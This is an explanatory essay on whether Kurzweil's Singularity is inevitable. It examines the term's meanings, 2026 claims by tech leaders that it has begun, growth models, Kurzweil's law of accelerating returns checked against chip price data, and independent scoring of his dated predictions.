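# Is the Singularity a matter of when, not if? Kurzweil's confidence and the record of long-range technology forecasts

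## What the Singularity is, and what "when, not if" claims

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technology, driven by intelligence greater than any human's, changes human life faster than people can follow. One of its best-known advocates is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who works for Google. He gave 2045 as the date in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and, as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* notes, kept it in the 2024 sequel. Kurzweil and many people who build technology are certain that the Singularity will happen and think only its date and form are open to debate, even though its advocates define it in several different ways.

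The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and early theorist of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which he wrote gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people know it could not go on. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, but later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, and Eden (2016) says in *The Singularity Controversy* that von Neumann forecast the Singularity's arrival. However, Ulam's sentence gives no date, does not mention intelligent machines and does not claim that the singularity is bound to happen.

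### Four meanings

In 2013, Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine overlapping theories of the Singularity, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the debate from Georgetown University's government department. Most current discussion uses one of four of these theories.

The loosest sense is accelerating change, in which progress speeds up until people can no longer keep pace with it. This is close to Ulam's sentence. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, meant roughly the same thing when he told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the Singularity had begun that year. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), he was referring to the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that humans struggle to match.

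An intelligence explosion is a more specific idea, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems and each step makes the next easier (Vinge and the argument that smarter machines will build smarter machines). Change could accelerate greatly without such a loop, for instance if people kept inventing useful tools at a growing rate.

Kurzweil's version adds a merger of people and machines. As Kahn summarises it, nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces let humanity escape the limits of its biology. Kurzweil defines the merger broadly. In remarks that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed under the question of merging brains with AI, he said people have already put language inside a machine, and called this "a way of us expanding who we are". Eden thinks that failing to separate this scenario from the machine-only one has caused endless confusion, because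 writers usually present the merger as a triumph for humanity and machine superintelligence as a possible threat to its existence.

In the last, mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The historian Henry Adams used a similar idea over a century ago when he extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and, as Fisher and Severini recount, predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Eden argues that today's usage owes more to black holes than to this mathematical sense. An outside observer can see nothing past a black hole's event horizon. The metaphor is about a similar limit on what people can foresee, which doesn't require any measured quantity to become infinite.

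### Has it already happened?

The meanings matter because several prominent people now say that the Singularity has started. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk had said much the same in January. On November 22 Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived and added "Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

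They have a decent case under the first meaning. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers addressing more than 370 open problems in mathematics. Kahn reports that people are expected to need months, perhaps years, to work through the proofs, so in that one field change has outpaced the people who follow it.

It is harder to tell whether the intelligence explosion has begun. Altman described AI's help with AI research in 2025 as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, saw the "first stirrings" of such self-improvement in 2026 but noted that the systems could not yet learn continually on the job. He also thought that people might cross the line without noticing, as someone falling into a large black hole would.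 The Singularity has not happened in either of the other two senses, since nobody has merged with a machine in the way Kurzweil describes and nothing has become infinite.

People can therefore say "yes", "partly" or "no" about the same year while agreeing on the facts. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained in The Week that none of the executives "has actually defined what they mean", which seems fair. But his own verdict that the Singularity has not arrived also depends on a definition. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he takes the word to mean a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Clark's version does not require that step. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk's November post that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. That is a good objection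 to the claim of superintelligence in every domain, but it has little bearing on whether science has sped up.

Musk's use of the term is inconsistent even within the year. In July, six months after saying that the world had entered the Singularity, he told *The Economist* that superintelligent AI was now inevitable and that nobody could stop or slow it, as Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports. He seems to mean that superintelligence is still to come, in which case his Singularity began before what most accounts treat as its cause.

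### Three claims in one

"It is a matter of when, not if" bundles together three claims of increasing strength:

1. The Singularity is possible.
2. It will happen at some time.
3. It will happen by a given year.

Each claim entails the ones above it, but each step down needs its own argument. Someone might accept that superintelligent machines are possible and still expect a war, an economic collapse or a deliberate decision to keep them from being built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects superintelligence soon. But in November 2026 he called it "lazy" to treat it as inevitable and think only about making it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

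The second and third claims fit together in a simple formula. For any year t,

P(by t) = P(ever) × P(by t, given that it ever happens).

The first factor on the right is about "if" and the second is about "when". Suppose Ana is certain the Singularity will come, so her P(ever) is 1, and gives it a 40% chance of coming by 2045. Ben gives it a 50% chance of ever coming, but thinks that if it does come, there is an 80% chance it will come by 2045. Ana's probability for 2045 is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A survey that asked only about 2045 would show them agreeing, even though they disagree about whether the Singularity is inevitable.

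Now let 2045 pass with no Singularity under whatever definition they agreed on. The probability that it still comes later is

(P(ever) − P(by t)) / (1 − P(by t)).

For Ben this is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, down from 50%. For Ana it is 0.6/0.6, still 1. The missed date refutes only the third claim. It gives Ben a good reason to doubt the second, because he had expected the event early or not at all, but it gives Ana none, and no later missed date will either. Adams's deadline of 2025 passed without a line to infinity, and someone who shared his conviction could have picked another year. Only an argument about the first two claims could change Ana's mind, such as a reason to think that the event is impossible or that something could block it permanently.

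Ana and a more cautious believer correspond to two camps that Fisher and Severini distinguish. "Strong transformationalists" hold that technology will inevitably transform humanity in a radical way, while "weak transformationalists" hold that this is likely. Kurzweil, who has called the Singularity humanity's "destiny", is in the strong camp, where Fisher and Severini also place Altman. Their main example of a weak transformationalist is Bostrom, who made the outcome conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both likely but neither guaranteed. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast technology over the long run but reject the transformationalists' curves. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts at all, so they would presumably decline to fill in Ana's and Ben's formula.

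Fisher and Severini think the strong camp carries a very heavy burden. It has to be sure that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history follows a steady pattern over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They wrote in January 2025, and the first requirement looks easier to meet now. In November 2026 the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since the nineteenth century. Whatever philosophers call that ability, machines can plainly do intellectual work of the highest difficulty. The proof does not settle the other two requirements, which are about the course of history.

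They are also suspicious of the weak camp's probabilities. Bostrom took his from surveys of experts, and they suspect many of those experts had already absorbed Singularity thinking. Only 31% of the people invited to the more recent survey answered it. The worry about who responds is reasonable, but how much this shifted the answers remains conjecture.

### Terms for scoring forecasts

A *hit rate* is the share of a set of forecasts judged to have come true, under a stated rule for lateness and vagueness. The rule can matter as much as the forecasts, since a prediction for 2010 that comes true in 2013 is a miss under a strict rule and a hit under a lenient one. Ulam said that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came. We can't calculate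 a hit rate from this account because it doesn't include a full list of the guesses.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a single result cannot show whether a 70% forecast was good. A forecast of 100% is the exception, since one miss shows that it was too high.

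A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and a *reference class* is the set of past events that someone chooses as comparable. Choosing the class is most of the problem for the Singularity, although it is easy for house fires. One person might count earlier technologies whose promoters called them certain, and another might count earlier jumps in the speed of economic growth. These classes will probably give very different base rates, and no one can decide which class the Singularity belongs to by arithmetic alone.

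### Growth that levels off, continues or explodes

Much of the case for certainty rests on the shape of a curve, and one equation covers most of the shapes:

dx/dt = a·x^p.

Here x is the thing that grows (computing power, say), dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and a is a positive constant. The exponent p describes how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. When p = 1, growth is exponential. Each unit of x contributes equally to the increase, and the doubling time stays the same for ever. When p is below 1, each unit contributes less as x rises, so x keeps growing but every doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each unit contributes more as x rises, and the doublings come faster and faster. This is hyperbolic growth. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and if x starts at x₀ the formula reaches infinity at

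t* = 1 / (a·(p − 1)·x₀^(p − 1)).

The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and grow at 2% a year at the outset (a = 0.02).

| Exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | never |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | never |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | 50 years |

The last two rows are easy to confuse when described in words. Fisher and Severini describe possible futures in terms of innovations and the bottlenecks that hold them up. The result is stagnation if bottlenecks dominate, a steady state if the two balance, and a singularity if innovations dominate. They put both the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns in the last group. But ordinary exponential growth, however dramatic, never becomes infinite, so it doesn't produce a date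 by itself. To get a date, a forecaster has to add a threshold from outside the curve, as Musk did when he predicted in July 2026 that AI computing power would exceed the sum of human intelligence within five years.

An exponential also has no special point on it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any position on such a curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that you are at a critical moment is poor evidence that you are. Altman likewise calls progress "one smooth curve" and concludes that the Singularity "happens bit by bit". A smooth exponential fits badly with Eden's finding that all careful accounts of the Singularity include superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity, because it supplies only the acceleration.

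Hyperbolic growth does give a date, t*, at which the growing quantity would become infinite. But no physical quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world at some point before t*, and it doesn't predict what happens then.

One common possibility is an S-curve, growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard version adds one factor to the exponential equation:

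dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K),

where K is the ceiling. When x is 1% of K, the extra factor is 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. At half of K the factor has fallen to 0.5, and growth in absolute terms is at its fastest. After that it slows towards zero. Early data therefore say very little about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, has argued for years that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Forecasters who expect a ceiling can also misjudge where it is. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising.

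## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil agrees with Modis that every individual technology eventually levels off. He thinks progress as a whole does not, because people switch to a new technology when the old one nears its limit, and he expects them to keep doing so. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. His certainty rests mainly on this law, which he has set out in a 2001 essay and in his 2005 and 2024 books.

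### The argument

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that progress speeds up exponentially through a feedback loop. Each stage of an evolutionary process yields better methods, which are used to produce the next stage, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. In a second loop, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth should itself grow.

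Kurzweil uses the word "paradigm" for a general approach to a problem, such as making computers faster by shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. When one reaches its limits, a new one takes over, and growth across the whole series stays exponential.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards, which he called double exponential growth. Computing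 power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He also considers the standard objection that exponential growth uses up its resources, as rabbits did in Australia. He answers that technology's main resource is the power of its own tools, which grows as it is used. He accepts that matter and energy set a limit, but thinks nobody will come near it this century.

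From this Kurzweil concluded that most forecasters were ignoring "the inevitable emergence of computers that match and ultimately vastly exceed" the human brain. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, notes that he still calls AGI inevitable in his 2024 book.

Kurzweil applies the law to far more than computers. In Fisher and Severini's account of the 2005 book, he traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and human technology. The evidence for this broader version is weak, because each of the early steps happened only once, as far as anyone knows, and whoever compiles the list decides which events count. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, which would make almost any list of milestones appear to accelerate. The computing data are much better because other people can check them.

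### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, it is 2 at the end of the first decade, 4 at the end of the second and 1,024 at the end of the tenth. Counting each whole decade at its closing rate gives

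10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same rule reproduces another of his figures, a century of progress in only 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. But the rate reaches its closing value only at the very end of each decade, so this overstates the total. With continuous growth the sum becomes an integral,

∫ 2^(t/10) dt from 0 to 100 = (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years,

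and the first century's worth takes 30 years instead of 25.

The shortcut does little harm, because anyone who finds 20,000 years of progress plausible would also accept 15,000. The bigger problem is that progress in general, unlike computing speed, has no unit, and Kurzweil has no independent way to measure how much of it occurs in a year. He got the 20,000-year figure by multiplying out his assumption about doubling.

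### The model and its formula

For computing he offers a small mathematical model. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C₁ and C₂ are constants:

V = C₁·W

W = C₂·∫V dt.

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together the two equations give dW/dt = C₁·C₂·W. This is the previous section's growth equation with p = 1, so knowledge grows as an ordinary exponential.

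To get the upward bend, Kurzweil adds total spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially on its own. Now dW/dt = C₁·C₂·N·W. The growth rate of W is C₁·C₂·N, which rises exponentially, and so W is a true double exponential. Kurzweil seems to have slipped in solving this. With C_a to C_d as constants, his printed answer is

V = C_a·(C_b^(C_c·t))^(C_d·t),

and multiplying the exponents turns it into C_a·C_b^(C_c·C_d·t²). That is exponential in t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential the growth rate rises by the same percentage each year.

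The slip doesn't affect his forecasts, because he fitted a different curve to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This formula is a true double exponential. It gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 15 months in 2000 and under 11 months in 2026.

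Both formulas give a finite number for any year, however distant, unlike the curves in "Growth curves that reach infinity on a date: von Foerster's 1960 forecast". In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil explains that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and that "exponential growth does not imply infinity".

### The curve against real chips

The fitted curve is specific enough to test. It gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023 and about 10^17 for 2026. Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second per connection), and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023.

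A thousand dollars bought about a hundredth of the computing power that Kurzweil's curve predicted. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. David Honigmann, reviewing the book in *The Spectator*, gives the 2005 level as about 12 million computations per second per dollar. Together, these figures give 1.3 × 10^14 computations per second per $1,000. Honigmann's own figure for the present is lower, at 48 billion per dollar, or roughly 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. The curve is too high by a factor of 80 on the first figure and 220 on the second. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a newsletter essay that uses the data in Kurzweil's appendix, also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude.

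Chip prices collected by the research group Epoch AI also put computing power per dollar below Kurzweil's curve. The best chip for the money in its data, Google's TPU v6e, delivers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. A bit-operation is a smaller unit than one of Kurzweil's calculations, but even if each counted as a full calculation, $1,000 would buy 3.6 × 10^15 per second, 30 times less than the curve gives for 2026. At eight bit-operations to a calculation, the gap is a factor of about 240. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two.

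Kurzweil's projection also includes a generous allowance. From 2000 onwards, it assumes the simple operations that neural networks use, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Google designed its TPU chips for such operations, so the comparison already takes the allowance into account.

Kurzweil's forecast of computing power per dollar in 2023, made 22 years ahead, was too high by a factor of 100. His curve reached the actual 2023 level in 2017, so the hardware was six years late. That's a respectable result, and much better than anyone would have got by assuming that chips were about to stop improving.

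The shape of the curve was less accurate. Between 2005 and 2023 it rises about 220,000-fold, with a doubling time that averages 12 months and keeps shrinking. A gain of 11,200-fold over those years means a doubling every 16 months, the figure Kurzweil himself now gives. Epoch AI's data show even slower growth. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a doubling every 21 months over some nine years, while the curve rises about 770-fold over the same period. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for machine-learning processors. The estimates differ partly because chips have moved to simpler arithmetic, which only some measures count as a gain. All of them show slower growth than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001.

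So growth has remained exponential, but the percentage growth rate has not kept rising. Kurzweil seems to have accepted this without saying so. In 2001 he stressed that his data did not form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but in the introduction to his 2024 book he describes the chart as "a roughly straight line".

The new data also do not include a clear change of paradigm. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would follow. The 2023 machine in his latest data, Google's TPU v5e, is still an integrated circuit, although a specialised one. Integrated circuits, his fifth paradigm, have lasted longer than he forecast. This supports his claim that exponential growth continues, but the evidence that a new paradigm will replace an exhausted one is still limited to the four transitions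 he already had in 2001.

### From hardware to 2045

Kurzweil's curve needs a threshold to give a date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how the 2005 book arrives at one:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computation, or a billion times $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore add 10^26 calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
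4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new computers will add 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all those brains.
5. An expansion of that size will transform human capability profoundly, and this is the Singularity.

Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s as the date of the Singularity because he thinks merely matching human brainpower would not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, can't see why a profound disruption would wait for a factor of a billion. *Halfway to the Singularity* asks why he did not pick a million or a trillion. The choice matters because, at one doubling every 16 months, each factor of 1,000 takes 13 years, so choosing a trillion instead of a million delays the date by 27 years.

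Going from the first step (10^17) to the fourth (10^26) in about 13 years would also take 30 doublings, one every five months. The top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s is 1,000 times higher than 10^17, but even from there the doublings would have to come every eight months. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months from its 2023 level, it will reach 10^17 around 2036, only a few years late, and 10^26 in the mid-2070s. With Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.1 years, the dates are 2043 and shortly after 2100. Most of the case for 2045 in particular therefore depends on the acceleration, the part of the forecast that has failed.

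AI Impacts also lists smaller gaps. Kurzweil compares a year's production of computers with the whole stock of human brains, though this matters little if computers last only a few years. He also points out that machines have some advantages over brains, such as accuracy, but this does not show that they are better overall.

His best defence is that exponential growth limits how far an error in his estimates can shift the date. If the brain needs far more computing than he estimated, the date moves by years or decades. The table compares the delays he gave in 2001 with those at the slower rates.

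| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Kurzweil's 2001 model | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 years | 13 years | 21 years |
| 1 million | 17 years | 27 years | 42 years |
| 1 billion | 24 years | 40 years | 63 years |

Without the acceleration, the delays are long enough to invalidate a forecast for 2045. They are still short by historical standards, and if the growth continues, even a billionfold error matters little to someone who cares only about whether machines will ever match the brain.

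### Will the next technology arrive?

Modis and Kurzweil disagree about whether that proviso holds. A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential if each new technology raises the ceiling enough and arrives soon enough. For example, if each technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every 20 years, growth averages a doubling every two years for as long as the series lasts, even though every technology in it levels off.

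Now suppose that new technologies keep arriving on time but each brings a smaller improvement, first by a factor of 1,000, then 32, then 6, where each factor is the square root of the one before. The total improvement never exceeds a factor of a million, however many technologies follow, because the exponents of 10 (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ...) add up to 6. The series then forms one large S-curve, as Modis would expect. If the ceilings instead keep rising 1,000-fold but the waits stretch from 20 years to 40 and then 80, growth never stops but keeps slowing down.

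The early history of all three series could look the same. Kurzweil's record shows that the jumps have been large and prompt in one industry for about a century, and he claims in his law that they will stay large and prompt. Modis set the ceiling for internet adoption too low, but there could still be a ceiling.

The physical limits on computing are at least very far away. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), said that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely and that industry plans at the time allowed for perhaps a 100-fold increase in computing power. One reader objected in the comments that anyone who accepts a limit is only guessing where it is. Another, Tyler Emerson, replied with the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10^50 calculations per second. That is 10^24 times Kurzweil's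 figure for all human brains. The first reader called this highly speculative, but a much better argument than the length of the trend so far. Lloyd's figure removes one reason for thinking the Singularity impossible, but it doesn't show whether engineers will find an affordable way to approach that limit.

### Software and the brain

Kurzweil said as early as 2001 that fast hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" without the right software. Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen based his objection on this need for software in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises the three ways he saw to get it: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. He thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because it would require science to accelerate massively. He instead expected a "complexity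 brake", in which each step gets harder as scientists learn more about a system as intricate as the brain.

Kurzweil's case for the software also rests on exponential trends. In the 2005 book he reported that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling every year or so, and he expected working models to follow close behind. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the timing of this progress with that of the hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. He also argued in 2001 that the brain is simpler than it looks. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, which leaves roughly 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. This is a good reason to think the design is finite and fairly compact, but a weaker reason to think people will soon understand it,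 since a short program can be very hard to decipher.

AI developers took the third route, training large neural networks on text and other data without a detailed understanding of the brain or a copy of one. Allen's doubts about neuroscience may well have been right, but his conclusion required that none of the three routes work before 2045. The third has already advanced far enough for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics.

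Kurzweil deserves some credit, because one of his scenarios in 2001 was a system of neural networks that would learn to read and then work through "all of the world's literature", which is close to what happened. However, he considered brain scanning the most compelling route, and the exponential trends he cited for software were trends in brain research. He was right that the software would come, but it came mostly for a reason his law had not singled out.

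### Ideas that get harder to find

Allen's brake has a measurable counterpart in economics. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind it. For Moore's law, they found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, but only because research effort grew by about 7% a year.

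This goes to the heart of Kurzweil's model. His constant C₂ says that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, relative to its power. If ideas get harder to find, each unit of knowledge helps less than the one before, and the equation becomes

dW/dt = c·N·W^p, with p below 1.

When N grows exponentially, the solution eventually grows exponentially too, at 1/(1 − p) times the rate of N. The chip figures, 35% against 7%, correspond to a p of about 0.8. The fit is loose, because Kurzweil's N stands for spending on computation and Bloom's team counted researchers. In Kurzweil's version, growing resources make growth faster than exponential, whereas in the version that fits the chip industry, they are needed to sustain exponential growth, which ends if the resources stop growing.

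Kurzweil could reply that resources do keep growing, because better technology attracts more money. This is his second feedback loop, and it has held for a long time. A newer reply is that AI can supply the researchers. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a blog essay from late 2026, sets out the current evidence on AI research. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, while the evaluator METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If machines do most of the research, N depends on W and the equation changes again, as discussed in "Vinge and the argument that smarter machines will build smarter machines".

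### What cheap computing is worth

Even if computing hardware keeps improving along Kurzweil's curve, whether it transforms human life depends on how people use it. Quiggin noted in his 2005 review that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. Computing and communications had advanced rapidly while much else had stayed the same.

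He saw two possible futures. In one, computers go on doing mostly the same things, computing becomes almost free, its contribution to economic growth fades to zero, and the rest of the economy keeps growing slowly. In the other, digital methods take over one activity after another, and each speeds up to the pace of the computer industry. He wrote that this had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990.

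The elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how much more people buy when its price falls, determines which future comes about. If the elasticity is ε, spending on computing varies as price^(1 − ε). If the price halves and ε = 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more, so computing takes a growing share of the economy. With ε = 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. Steady growth at the familiar 3% or so requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

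He also suggested why the economy might stay balanced there. In some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement needs exponentially more computation, so exponential growth in hardware produces only steady progress. In 2005 he judged that the elasticity was a little above one. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he would not rule out a burst of unprecedented growth.

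Kurzweil was far more confident about the economy. In 2001 he took a rise in US productivity growth, from 1.6% a year before 1994 to 2.4% and then above 5% in one quarter of 2000, as a sign that productivity had reached the steep part of an exponential curve. Productivity growth slowed instead. *Halfway to the Singularity* calculates that US productivity rose 36% between 1990 and 2004 but only 18% between 2005 and 2019, while computing power per dollar grew thousands of times over. Kurzweil argues that official statistics miss improvements in quality worth about 1% a year. That may be true, but correcting a steady undercount would raise growth in every year without making it accelerate.

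Those figures stop before the present wave of AI. Quiggin has republished his review twice since. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), he likened superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. That comparison is hard to reconcile with what AI has done in mathematics this year. His preface to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (November 2026) is more careful. He writes that superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics while changing others little. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" but thinks no one can tell for sure.

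The elasticity argument and the work on research productivity together describe how exponential growth could end long before any physical limit. If people stop spending more on computing as it gets cheaper, research funding stops growing too. If ideas are also getting harder to find, progress slows. Nothing suggests that this is happening now, but Kurzweil's law doesn't exclude it.

### Eventually, or by 2045?

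If Kurzweil is wrong about the fitted curve, the double exponential or the billionfold threshold, that affects only when the Singularity would happen, not whether it would. The missed hardware milestone did not hold AI back, because companies run their systems in huge data centres and made up for the shortfall in price-performance by spending more.

He has other reasons for expecting the Singularity eventually. Brains show that ordinary matter can produce human intelligence, and the known physical limits allow far greater intelligence. Even growth at half the speed he expected would make up for very large errors in his estimates within a century. People also have strong commercial reasons to keep improving their machines. These are good arguments that greater-than-human intelligence is possible and likely, and they look stronger in 2026 than they did in 2001.

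These arguments fall short of certainty because each depends on growth continuing long enough to produce the Singularity. Four changes of technology in one industry do not guarantee a fifth, and investment has to continue in the meantime. Kurzweil also warns in the 2024 book that a devastating pandemic or a chain reaction of self-replicating machines could become an existential catastrophe, and that if people fail to meet such challenges, "our very survival is in question". Someone who takes that danger seriously has to put the chance of the Singularity ever happening below 100%.

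## Kurzweil's dated predictions and how they turned out

Kurzweil's confidence also rests on his record. He has published dated forecasts since the 1980s. By his own count, 86% of his predictions for a single year came true, but his admirers often cite that figure as if it covered all his forecasts.

### Where the 86% comes from

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed his own 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he thought it likely to come true within the next year or two, which he considered close enough because the book gave its dates by decade.

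Earlier the same year, Kurzweil had given a different count. After the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions that seemed to have failed, Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. The science journalist John Rennie reported the exchange in his critique *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010).

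The 86% figure leaves out Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which were much less accurate, but people now quote it as if it covered his whole career. A profile by the Russian news agency РИА Новости, *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), applies it to his forecasts in general. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, put it in the title of a newsletter, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* (2026).

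### What outside assessors found

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online, so he organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people took part, and one of them marked all 172. Of the statements they assessed, they rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

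In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, using 105 statements in random order. He told volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019, to interpret ambiguous statements as they saw fit, and to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 assessments, and 24 of those people assessed every statement. About half the assessments were an outright "false".

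| Who scored | Predictions for | Statements | True or nearly | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
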